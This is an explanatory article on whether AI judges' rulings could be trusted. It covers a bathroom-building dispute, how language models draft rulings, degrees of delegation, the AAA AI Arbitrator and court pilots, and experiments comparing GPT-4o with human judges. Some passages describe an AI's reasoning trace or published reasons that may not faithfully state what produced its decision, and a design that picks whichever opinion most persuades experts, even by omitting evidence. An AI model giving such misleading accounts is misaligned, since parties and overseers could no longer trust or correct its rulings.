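# AI judges: whether their rulings could be trusted and how judicial wisdom would be tested

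## What a judge does and what an AI judge would be

Adjudication means making a binding decision on a dispute by finding the facts and applying law to them. Judges do it in courts, and arbitrators do it privately for parties who have agreed to accept the result. An AI judge would be an artificial intelligence system whose output settles the dispute. A system that only helps a human decide is not an AI judge, however much of the work it does. The systems that lawyers now have in mind are mostly language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and write an answer to a prompt piece by piece, with some randomness.

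Whether anyone could trust an AI judge's rulings depends on what judging involves, most of which is visible even in a small case.

### A dispute over a bathroom

Suppose a builder agrees to refit a bathroom for £9,000. The owner pays £6,000 but refuses to pay the last £3,000 because the shower leaks and the tiles are out of line. The builder blames the leak on a £200 seal. The owner has a £4,500 quote to strip the room and start again.

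The builder sues the owner. The U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes how this works in federal court. The builder files a complaint and serves a copy on the owner, the two sides exchange documents and the names of witnesses, and judges encourage them to settle. If they do not settle and neither wants a jury, a judge hears the case alone. Each side must have the chance to answer the other. A ruling that denied the owner that chance would be bad even if the owner did owe the money.

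Then the judge has to find out what happened, such as whether the shower leaked from the first day or somebody cracked the tray later. In most cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties agree about the law and disagree about the events. In a civil case the judge asks which version is more likely than not. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a judge may not leave a case undecided because the matter is unclear. Rules on the burden of proof then determine who loses. If the owner has to prove the defect and the evidence is evenly balanced, the owner loses on that point. A human or AI judge who simply picked the better-told story would skip this step, which the law requires.

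The judge next chooses the law that applies. If the owner counts as a consumer, a consumer statute may displace the general law of contract, and the judge needs the version in force when the builder did the work. Some of this law will consist of rules, which fix the result once the judge knows the facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mile per hour speed limit, and a contract term that makes invoices payable within 28 days works the same way. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves the judge to decide whether the builder met it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its content before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. A judge who applies a standard therefore also does a little of the lawmaker's work.

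Earlier decisions fill in some of that content. A precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow or may take guidance from. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a lower court must follow a higher one even when it thinks the higher one got the law wrong. Two building cases bear on the bathroom. In the first, which isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva* summarises for surveyors, a contractor installed a heating system for £560 and left defects that would cost £174 to put right. The trial judge awarded him the price less £174. The English Court of Appeal gave him nothing because he had not "substantially performed" the contract, a test that takes into account both the nature of the defects and the relative cost of repair. In the second, a New York case described in Whitney's *Economics 319*, a builder put up a country house for more than $77,000, some of the pipe came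 from the wrong manufacturer, and the owner held back $3,483.46. The builder won. The New York Court of Appeals explained in a short follow-up ruling, *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), that a "trivial and innocent" defect entitles the owner only to damages. A county court judge in England must follow the heating case and may find the pipe case persuasive, but has no duty to follow it.

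Whether the heating case decides the bathroom case depends mostly on a finding of fact. The heating repairs came to 31% of the price. The bathroom repairs come to about 2% if the builder is right about the seal and 50% if the owner is right about the whole room. The line falls somewhere between those two figures, but no court has said exactly where. The judge can also "distinguish" the precedent, which means pointing to a difference in the facts and making a narrower ruling that still fits the earlier result. The heating contractor had refused to fix his system, so a builder who offered to come back with a new seal could argue that this case is different.

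A remedy is the order the court makes at the end of a case, and it is where a judge has the most discretion. In *Darlington Borough Council v Wiltshier Northern Ltd* an English appeal judge said that damages for bad building work are usually the cost of repair, unless that cost is out of all proportion to the benefit. This can be hard to apply. In *G W Atkins Ltd v Scott* the trial judge thought a roof's defects were mostly cosmetic and awarded £250 instead of the cost of a complete retiling, and the owner's appeal failed. The Estates Gazette's *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth and another* describes a swimming pool that was shallower than the contract specified, though still safe for diving and worth no less. The trial judge refused the owner the cost of rebuilding it, the Court of Appeal granted it, and the House of Lords reversed the Court of Appeal. For the bathroom,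 the defensible outcomes range from awarding the builder £2,800 to awarding the owner £1,500.

Finally, the judge gives reasons. *Rule 52* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010) requires a US federal judge sitting without a jury to set out the facts and state the conclusions of law separately. The findings can be brief, but the committee responsible for the rule wrote in 1946 that they should be the judge's own and not the argumentative statements of the winning lawyer. Reasons give the loser something to appeal against. But an appeal court leaves findings of fact alone unless they are "clearly erroneous", partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, so a judge who wrongly believed the builder about the seal may never be corrected.

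### Formalism and realism

There are two old theories of what the judge was doing here. Formalism holds that judges decide, or ought to decide, by legal rules alone. Realism holds that policy, morality and personal reactions also influence them. Suppose the builder works alone and will go bankrupt without the £3,000, while the owner is rich and rude to the court. None of this is legally relevant, so a formalist judge ignores it. A realist expects it to affect the ruling anyway, perhaps by making the builder's account of the seal seem slightly more credible, or by leading the judge to read "substantially performed" a little more loosely. The judge need not mention this influence in the written judgment.

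Posner and Saran (2026) treat the difference as one of degree, but it still matters a good deal for AI. In *Judge AI*, they gave a language model an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Someone who holds formalism as an ideal will see a machine that ignores the bankruptcy as an improvement on the human, while someone who thinks good judges sometimes bend a rule to avoid a bad result may see the same behaviour as a defect.

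Asking judges how they decide does not settle the dispute between the theories. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the main opinion in the pipe case, remarked in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* that a judge asked by a layman to explain the process will soon fall back on the excuse that outsiders cannot understand the language of the craft. In the book's last lecture, *Adherence to Precedent*, he says that in the hardest cases, where no existing rule covers the situation, an impartial arbiter declares what fair and reasonable people who know the community's habits and standards ought to have done. That calls for practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and choose well when no rule settles it.

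### How a language model produces a ruling

A language model receives the case as text. Someone assembles a prompt from the case file, containing an instruction ("you are the judge; decide whether the owner must pay"), the claim and the defence, the witness statements, the contract, and whatever law seems relevant. Some systems also search a legal database and add what they find. The model never watches the builder give evidence. Linna and Linna observe that training it on more law does not help it much to establish the facts, because statutes and cases contain nothing about who was where on a given day.

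The model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. For example, after the words "the builder has" in a draft ruling, the model might give a 70% chance to "substantially" and 30% to "failed". The sentences that follow will build on whichever word is drawn. Two runs on the same file can therefore end in opposite orders, each with fluent reasons.

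A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the 70–30 split unchanged, while 0.7 turns it into 77–23 and 0.3 into 94–6. Near zero, the model almost always writes "substantially". This makes the ruling repeatable, which is somewhat useful, but it hides the underlying uncertainty without reducing it.

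Posner and Saran show this with a real file from a war-crimes appeal. They gave GPT-4o instructions, agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, a precedent and the trial judgment. The trial judgments averaged about 229,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that GPT-4o could process at once, so the researchers had it write summaries and decide from those. GPT-4o is now an old model, and several newer ones they tried could read everything. They set the temperature at 0.7 and ran each version of the case 25 times, changing only the "seed", a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. In one version the model upheld the conviction 24 times and reversed it once. That difference came only from the random draws, whereas human judges differ from one another because of their experience and outlook.

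Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step working produced before the answer and often hidden from the user. In the bathroom dispute, the model might use it to list the defects, work out £200 as a share of £9,000, try out the heating case, then reconsider and start over. The ruling that the parties receive is a separate, tidier text. The model generates both token by token, and neither is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what actually produced the decision.

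### Five degrees of delegation

A court can give an AI more or less of a judge's work. The AI can do research, write up a decision the judge has already made, draft a decision for the judge to approve, make a provisional decision that can be appealed to a human, or make the final decision.

Research help is the mildest use of AI in judging. The judge asks for the law on substantial performance and gets a memorandum. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes a commercial tool that produces one within minutes, with arguments and cases for each side. Language models have invented cases, and lawyers have embarrassed themselves by citing them. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a real case that the memorandum leaves out is harder to notice.

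In drafting after the decision, the judge settles on £700 off the invoice and then has the system write the reasons. Judges delegated this kind of work long before AI. *Memorandum from Hall to Liebman* describes federal trial judges who announced the result and asked the winning side's lawyers to draft the findings. Hall objects that judges should not abandon fact-finding to counsel. Delegation also removes a check, because a judge who writes out why the figure is £700 can discover that it should be £400. A language model may write the reasons without any such correction. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a realist would, it reached the same result as before and gave different reasons for it.

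A draft for approval reverses the order, since the system proposes the £700 and the judge signs or changes it. People call this a human in the loop. Ehrlich sees a model for it in one division of the California Court of Appeal, which sends the parties a tentative opinion before they argue. He has heard the justices there discuss "what the tentative says" as though someone outside the room had written it, and he thinks AI could do the drafting. He also points out that courts want AI drafts because they are short of time, but checking a draft properly takes time. If the draft leaves out the owner's photograph of a puddle on the day after the job finished, the judge can discover that only by going back to the file.

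When an AI advises a human judge, testing the AI alone is not enough, because a good model and a good judge could still make poor decisions together. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on risk-scoring tools in bail, sentencing and parole. Dyevre separates the question of how an algorithm compares with judges from the question of how its advice changes what judges do, and he finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond.

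A system whose provisional decisions take effect unless somebody appeals to a human is an AI judge, at least for everyone who does not appeal. Posner and Saran can imagine such a system for low-stakes disputes that call only for the mechanical application of rules. Much would depend on how far the human defers to the AI's findings on appeal. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure protect a trial judge's findings partly because that judge saw the witnesses. That reason does not apply when the AI and the reviewer read the same file. In 1985, however, the rules committee kept the protection even for findings based only on documents, for the sake of stability and economy. A busy court could defer to AI findings for the same reasons, and the right to appeal would then protect the losing party much less than it seems to.

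When an AI makes the final decision, no human looks at the case. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), a study of imagined futures for AI in legal conflicts, includes some in which AI judges issue binding rulings. According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), no country has a system in which AI replaces human judges, and an association of European administrative judges declared in May 2025 that it never should.

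A system can be trustworthy at one of these degrees and not at the next. One that misreads one file in fifty would waste some of a clerk's time as a research assistant, but as the final judge of 10,000 invoice cases a year it would decide 200 of them on a misreading, with no appeal for the losers. The kind of case also matters, whatever the degree. Linna and Linna would start with simple cases and move to complex ones only as methods improve. A court could sensibly allow provisional decisions on unpaid invoices but only research help in a custody dispute.

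### Six questions to keep apart

Suppose an AI judge orders the owner to pay £2,300. The ruling is accurate if that is the right sum. It is justified if the stated reasons are true, legally relevant and enough to support the sum, so a lucky guess would not be justified. The judge is consistent if it would rule the same way for another builder with the same facts, and for this builder if it ran the case again, though a consistent system can still be wrong every time. Wisdom is needed when the rules lead to £2,300 but that result would be unjust, or when the rules don't settle the case.

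The other two questions are less about the ruling than about the arrangement around it. The question of accountability is who could discover a mistake and who would have to answer for it. The question of authority is what entitles this system to take £2,300 from someone who never agreed to let it decide. Ehrlich's division of judicial fairness into accuracy, fidelity to law, disinterestedness, emotional discipline, productivity and conscience is useful, but all six are qualities of the decider or its work. An AI judge could score well on all six and the owner could still ask why its order is binding.

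## The proposal to let AI decide disputes

The proposal long predates the technology. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), the American law professor Anthony D'Amato imagined a computer that held every constitution, statute and reported decision of one jurisdiction and ruled on facts that an operator typed in. Nobody could build it then, and he did not claim otherwise. He asked what people would lose if a machine applied the law, and whether the "human judgment" they expected to miss was more than arbitrariness or bias.

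### A computer that scores cases

D'Amato made two large assumptions. The first was that existing law contains an answer to every case, even the hardest, and that somebody has found a procedure for extracting it. The second was that the computer has no discretion and always gives the same answer to the same facts.

His machine would use regression, a statistical method that fits an outcome to a set of recorded factors. Researchers would read the reported cases, list the facts that mattered to each court (perhaps fifty per case), and code the result as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. The computer would then work out whether a new set of facts better fitted the cases plaintiffs had won or those they had lost, and print a score. A score near 1 would mean the law almost wholly favours the plaintiff, and one near 0 a close case.

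In the bathroom dispute, the builder's lawyer would enter that the repair needs only a £200 seal and might get 0.8. The owner's lawyer would enter that the room needs stripping out and might get −0.7. Either lawyer could run both versions, so both would know before trial that the outcome depended on the cause of the leak. If the builder won on both versions, the owner would have no reason to continue. D'Amato thought a jury or some other human would still have to decide what caused the leak, because no foreseeable computer could find facts.

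He proposed starting with procedure, jurisdiction (which court hears a case) and choice of law (which state's law governs it), rather than with bathrooms. Litigants spend a great deal on these questions, partly because the side with the weaker case gains by dragging them out, and he thought mistakes about them did little harm. He wrote that the man in the street would prefer cheap and prompt decisions on such points to right ones. A higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and the legislature could reprogram the machine by passing a statute.

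One of his own examples makes this harder to accept. A passenger hurt in a car accident in Nebraska sued in Wisconsin, where everyone involved lived. Nebraska law would probably have barred the claim and Wisconsin law probably allowed it, so the choice of law largely determined whether the claim could proceed.

D'Amato conceded that his computer would freeze the common law, since each new decision would repeat the pattern of the old ones. He was content to leave reform to legislatures, which at least change the law before people act on it. He worried less about the researchers who code the cases, and probably too little. They must leave out irrelevant facts, or the computer might pick up a correlation between long surnames and winning. He expected lawyers to agree on what is irrelevant without much difficulty. But judges disagree about such questions, including whether it matters that the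 builder offered to come back with a new seal, so the coders would be exercising the judge's discretion once for everybody.

Language models do away with the coding, but their random draws break the second assumption.

### Judging the machine by its opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019), a law professor at UCLA, argued that if a program ever learned to write legal arguments as well as lawyers do, the same technology could serve as judges. This was a thought experiment at the time. Software that drafts legal arguments is now on sale, so his other premises deserve closer examination than whether such a program is possible.

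The first premise is that only a judge's output matters, not the method behind it. Volokh would treat an AI judge like a machine that reliably diagnoses illness, which patients should use whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The main objection comes from *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (Kerr and Mathen, 2014). As Volokh quotes the paper, following a rule means sharing in the social practices that give the rule its meaning, and a machine that never had a childhood and places no importance on obeying the rule cannot do that.

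Volokh replies by imagining two AI judges. Hal's programmers gave it the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. Volokh sees no reason to care that only Hal "follows" the rules if expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to them than Hal's.

This is a good answer for the cases in the test, but a weaker one for later cases. People care how a judge thinks partly because it helps them predict how the judge will rule on a new kind of dispute, and a panel that knew only Robby's past opinions would have little idea how Robby would rule on one. So a judge's method matters at least as evidence of future rulings, even to someone who cares only about results.

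Volokh's second premise is that the program doesn't have to be perfect, because the people it would replace aren't. He calls his trial the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. For example, the program and ten average human performers might each carry out ten tasks. A panel of ten experts would mark the work without knowing who did it, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human. The humans must come from the right pool for the job, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would compete with experienced appeal judges.

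However, an average does not show whether the same mistake is repeated across courts. Human judges make different mistakes, and when they disagree, an appeal court has a chance to notice. A single program used in every courtroom would make the same mistake in all of them, and lawyers would have a strong incentive to find and exploit it. Volokh himself names hacking and the exploitation of glitches as the practical problems that deserve most attention.

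Volokh's third premise is that the experts should grade opinions by whether they persuade. Experts disagree about which rulings are correct or wise, but each can report whether an opinion convinced them. To count as persuasive, an opinion must convince the reader that the right side won, not just impress them with its craft. The panel can also look for compassion if it wants to, and Volokh thinks a machine can produce compassionate judgments without feeling compassion.

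The system's design also follows from this premise. For each possible result *r*, the system writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates how persuasive that opinion is, *P(M(r))*. It then issues the result whose opinion scores highest. In the bathroom case it might write one opinion awarding the builder £2,800 and another awarding the owner £1,500, score them 0.6 and 0.7, and find for the owner. Volokh says the published reasons would be the best available case for the result, and need not be a true account of how the machine reached it. He thinks the same is often true of human judges' opinions. For disputed facts he proposes a different test, which uses recorded witnesses and cases where the organisers already know the truth.

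A system built to persuade expert readers may also learn what misleads them. Volokh would rely on retired judges, who have spent decades resisting clever advocates. But an opinion may persuade a retired judge precisely because it omits the owner's photograph of the puddle.

In the last step, Volokh would let an AI decide disputes if it passes the blind test and human judges almost never need to change its draft opinions. A law firm similarly checks a junior lawyer's drafts until it trusts them, then makes the lawyer a partner and stops checking. But judges may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they don't have time to review it carefully, and the number of unchanged drafts doesn't show which. The case for letting the AI decide therefore depends mostly on the blind test.

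Volokh accepts that AI judges in the ordinary American courts would require constitutional amendments. He also accepts that the public's refusal to recognise such judges might be reason enough not to have them, but he expects people to get used to the idea. As an example, he cites polls in which American approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, are less hopeful and expect AI adjudication to make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating.

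### Delay, cost and the cases nobody hears

The practical argument for AI judges is that they could reduce court delays. In England and Wales, where the bathroom dispute would be a small claim, the average time from claim to trial was about 50 weeks in January to March 2025, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. India's official National Judicial Data Grid showed more than 50 million pending cases in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (Morrison, 2020) reports that many courts in the United States have heavily overloaded dockets and cases that go on for years.

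A builder who is owed £3,000 might not be willing to wait 50 weeks. A lawyer could cost more than the invoice, and going to court means losing a day's pay, so the builder may well write the money off. For someone in that position, the dispute would go undecided without an AI judge.

D'Amato had already made this argument about therapy. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks back into questions. Psychiatrists' enthusiasm for it appalled him, and he concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". D'Amato thought this ignored cost, because most people could not afford a therapist and had to choose between a computer and nothing.

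Yet he thought the same reasoning failed for courts, because the parties do not pay the judge, small-claims courts keep their fees low, and small claims mostly depend on disputed facts, which his computer could not settle. He was partly right, since lawyers and evidence are usually the expensive part of a lawsuit, and replacing the judge does not make an expert report on a shower tray any cheaper. But judges are scarce even when the parties do not pay them, and the shortage causes delays. A language model can also compare two witness statements, which the 1977 machine could not, although it may not do this well.

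*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) raises the possibility of a two-tier system in which high-value disputes get long human deliberation and low-value ones go to an AI. How bad that would be depends on how low-value disputes are handled now. A builder who would otherwise have had no ruling gains from a quick AI one, but a builder who would have had a human hearing after 50 weeks loses that hearing in exchange for a faster ruling, and may not have chosen to. The risk is that a government introduces AI judges for people who would otherwise get no ruling, then stops paying for the human hearings that others would have had.

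More modest proposals avoid some of these problems by requiring the parties' consent. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts try AI in minor cases where all parties agree, perhaps with a right of appeal to a human judge. He was about to contest a traffic ticket himself, and would happily have let a "judge-bot" rule on it immediately. Volokh would begin with arbitration, where the parties already choose who decides. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and a range of acceptable results, then endorse an AI arbitrator whose decisions stayed within that range.

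Requiring consent also has a weakness, because one side usually benefits from delay. The owner of the bathroom is holding £3,000 and has little reason to agree to a ruling next month. D'Amato noticed the same problem in procedural litigation, where one side always has a motive to keep going. An opt-in system therefore attracts parties who both want the dispute finished, or who agreed to use it in their contract before they fell out.

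### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The best-documented attempt at something like this is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private arbitrations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, the arbitrator's equivalent of judgments. The association developed it with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It opened the service on 3 November 2025, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). At first the service took only two-party construction disputes in which both sides agreed to a decision based on documents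 alone. The association's current page, *AI Arbitrator*, offers it for commercial cases too.

An American version of the bathroom dispute would suit the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) well. The builder files the claim online and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to agree to the process. If the owner refuses, the builder gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it. If the owner agrees, the two sides take turns uploading their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round, and nobody testifies.

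The AI then summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and both parties can correct the summary. For example, the owner could point out that the photograph of the puddle is missing. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster. This is slightly odd, because the arbitrator will be checking the AI's work, but a party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias.

Next the AI analyses the key issues for the arbitrator and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final version, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties never see the draft or the analysis, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or only signed it. Afterwards they can ask to have clerical and calculation errors corrected, but not to have the merits reconsidered.

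This is the third degree of delegation, in which the AI drafts a decision for a human to approve. The American Arbitration Association tells prospective users that the AI does not make case decisions and works mainly as an analytical and summarising tool. The association is franker in its rules, under which both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human then reviews and finalises.

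The human signature also matters legally. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that under the current Federal Arbitration Act, American courts could not enforce an award made by an algorithm with no human involvement. A signature alone may not be enough everywhere, since Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

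The Association claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which it published three weeks before the launch, attributes almost the same numbers to "early testing", so they did not come from real disputes. The Association also told Bloomberg Government, for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, that case time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. Under the 2026 rules, parties who used all their time would take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the comment stage or any counterclaim. A case could finish in 30–45 days only if the parties filed early or the days were counted from a later starting point.

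The fee also limits how much the service can improve access to justice. The unpaid £3,000 is worth roughly $4,000, so the builder would have to pay more than half that amount to start a case. The award can shift the fee to the loser, but only after the builder has paid it. The fee would matter much less to a contractor with a $60,000 claim.

The AI arbitrator has had very little use so far. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives the latest available count of awards, which was zero as of March 2026. The firm blames this partly on the need for both sides to consent. Simson (2026) found in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that lawyers were excited about the tool but many were reluctant to be the first to use it. The Association's product page lists five industry prizes but doesn't give the number of decided cases.

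It has meanwhile added a Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's submission and produces a non-binding, simulated outcome. D'Amato expected his computer to have its main effect in a similar way, before trial, when lawyers would enter the facts they hoped to prove and find out whether the case was worth pursuing.

### Frankfurt, Taiwan and China

Courts have mostly kept to the lower degrees. The local court in Frankfurt receives more than 10,000 claims a year from airline passengers over delays and cancellations, and many differ only in the flight and the hours lost. The court's prototype system, Frauke, extracted these details from the pleadings and suggested suitable passages from earlier judgments. This puts Frauke at the second degree, because it helped write up decisions the judge had already made. Using software for these claims is sensible because European law fixes the compensation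 by distance, so once the judge knows what happened there is often little left to decide.

Taiwan planned to go a step further. In 2023 its Judicial Yuan, the body that runs the courts, announced a language model that would draft judgments in two common kinds of criminal case, drink-driving and helping fraudsters by lending them a bank account. The judge would check and finish the draft. The Judicial Yuan postponed the pilot after lawyers and reform groups objected. A draft that arrives before the judge has settled on a verdict belongs at the third degree, and here it would affect criminal defendants who had not opted in.

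China has the widest range of tools. Its courts use software to find similar cases, to warn judges when a proposed ruling departs from the usual pattern, and to generate routine documents. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model for work that includes drafting judgments. These tools range from the first degree to the third. The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of judges. Some foreign reports of Chinese "AI judges" describe much more limited tools, such as the animated judge that Beijing's internet court introduced in 2019 to answer litigants' questions about procedure.

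### Estonia's robot judge

The most famous AI judge, Estonia's "robot judge", never existed. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that the country's Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design it for small claims of less than €7,000. The two sides would upload their documents, the AI would issue a decision, and either side could appeal to a human. Newspapers, conference speakers and legal scholars repeated the story for years.

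In February 2022 the ministry published a denial under the heading "Estonia does not develop AI Judge". It called the story misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had no such project or ambition to start one. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps in the courts where it could. The robot judge in the *Wired* article would have been a fourth-degree system, whose provisional decisions stand unless somebody appeals. None of the real systems in Frankfurt, Taiwan, China or the American Arbitration Association goes that far.

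## Accurate rulings and the lack of an answer key

Before any court let an AI's ruling stand on its own, someone would have to show that the AI's rulings were accurate. In most fields, that means checking the system's results against an answer key, an independent record of the correct results that researchers call ground truth. A hospital can compare a program's reading of a scan with what the surgeon later finds, but courts have no independent record of which rulings were correct.

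Bail comes closer than most legal decisions to having an answer key. New York law told judges to decide it solely on the risk that the defendant would flee. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, whose statistical model predicted that risk much better than judges did from the same information. The study estimated that courts could jail 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. Even this answer key is incomplete, since nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in jail would have fled. Most disputes have no measurable target, so no later event will reveal, for example, whether the builder "substantially performed" the bathroom contract.

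### Four meanings of "accurate"

Legal cases have no answer key, so researchers have marked AI rulings against substitutes. A ruling can match what a court decided in the same case, the result the law requires, or the average of what many judges would decide, or it can survive an appeal. In an easy case, a good ruling does all four, which is probably why people use the one word "accurate" for them.

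In the bathroom dispute, they lead to different results. Suppose the leak came from the £200 seal, so the builder is legally owed £2,800. The county court judge believes the owner's expert instead and awards the owner £1,500. The builder appeals and loses, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Researchers then give the same file to twenty other judges. Twelve award the builder £2,800 and eight award the owner £1,500, so the average is £1,080 to the builder.

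An AI judge that awarded the owner £1,500 would match the court's decision and survive an appeal, but it would be wrong in law. An award of £2,800 to the builder would be right in law, but anyone marking it against the court's record would count it as an error. An award of £1,080 to the builder would match the average exactly, though none of the twenty judges would have ordered that sum and it fits neither account of the leak.

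Matching the law is closest to what people usually mean by accuracy, but it is hard to test. Somebody has to say what the law requires, and lawyers disagree about that in exactly the cases where a test would be most informative. Courts also apply the law to the facts that the parties prove, which may differ from what happened. If the builder has the burden of proof and no evidence about the seal, a ruling for the owner is correct on the evidence but wrong about the shower. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by telling everyone the facts, so their results cover applying the law but not deciding what happened, which is what most cases depend on.

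Survival on appeal is easy to count, but many losing parties never appeal, and a count of reversals treats all their cases as correct.

### Predicting is not deciding

Matching past decisions is the oldest of these measures, because courts publish decisions in large numbers. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues trained a program on the text of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. In 79% of cases, it correctly identified whether the court had found a violation. But it worked partly from the court's own statement of the facts, which the court publishes with the result and may have written to fit it. A year later, a model by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman predicted about 70% of the US Supreme Court's outcomes over almost two centuries, using only information available before each decision. Language models have since made both techniques look dated, but treating such percentages as a measure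 of judicial skill is still a problem.

Suppose a court affirms 80 of every 100 appeals. A program that always answers "affirm" without reading the case would be 80% accurate, but all of its mistakes would fall on the 20 people with good grounds for appeal. Scoring failed and successful appeals separately reveals this, because the program gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A single accuracy figure hides the problem, and that figure rises as the court affirms a larger share of appeals.

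GPT-4o did something similar when Posner and Saran asked it to forecast how many of 25 judges would uphold the war-crimes conviction, instead of deciding the appeal. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, although the precedent favoured conviction in two versions and opposed it in the other two. The researchers suspect that it relied on the general fact that most appeals fail.

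Their next test more directly separated predicting a ruling from making one. In Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), five fictional judges with different philosophies consider whether trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how each judge would rule on the war-crimes appeal. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. They then told it to decide the appeal itself, using each philosophy in turn. It upheld the conviction all five times, even under the philosophies of the two judges it had predicted would reverse.

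A forecaster can also use information that a judge must ignore. Research has long found that Supreme Court justices' votes partly follow the party of the president who appointed them. A forecaster should take this into account, but a judge would be wrong to decide a case by it. A forecaster has no reason to correct a court's mistakes either. If county courts had believed builders too readily for twenty years, a perfect forecaster would make the same mistake in the next year's cases. D'Amato's case-scoring computer would have repeated past mistakes by design.

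*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a recent pilot study of this kind, tests how well language models predict criminal sentences. Newer models are harder to test this way because they may remember the decision from training. Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since most disputes settle or end without a published opinion. For these reasons, Posner and Saran used invented variations on a case, so they could change the law and see whether the decision changed with it.

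### The war-crimes appeal

Their first experiment repeats one from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which 31 US federal judges received a file adapted from a real prosecution. The defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was the Yugoslav army's chief of staff and had supported the Bosnian Serb army while it attacked Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether someone who aids an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if the help was "specifically directed" at those crimes.

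The Perišić litigation shows how little a court's record can settle about whether a ruling is correct. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Perišić in 2011. Its appeals chamber acquitted him in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction. In 2014, in another defendant's case, the appeals chamber held that the prosecution did not have to prove specific direction. A program that found Perišić guilty would have matched the trial court, conflicted with his acquittal on appeal, and been consistent with the tribunal's latest statement of the law.

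Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and half received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the war and had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn treated the defendant's later attitude as legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war.

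Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. (In the corrected data that Posner and Saran used, the gap is about 37 percentage points.) Spamann and Klöhn then gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students responded to the precedent and not to the defendant (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024).

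The weak effect of precedent does not seem to be due to the small sample of 31 judges. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries, including Brazil, China, France and the United States, and again found no effect of precedent.

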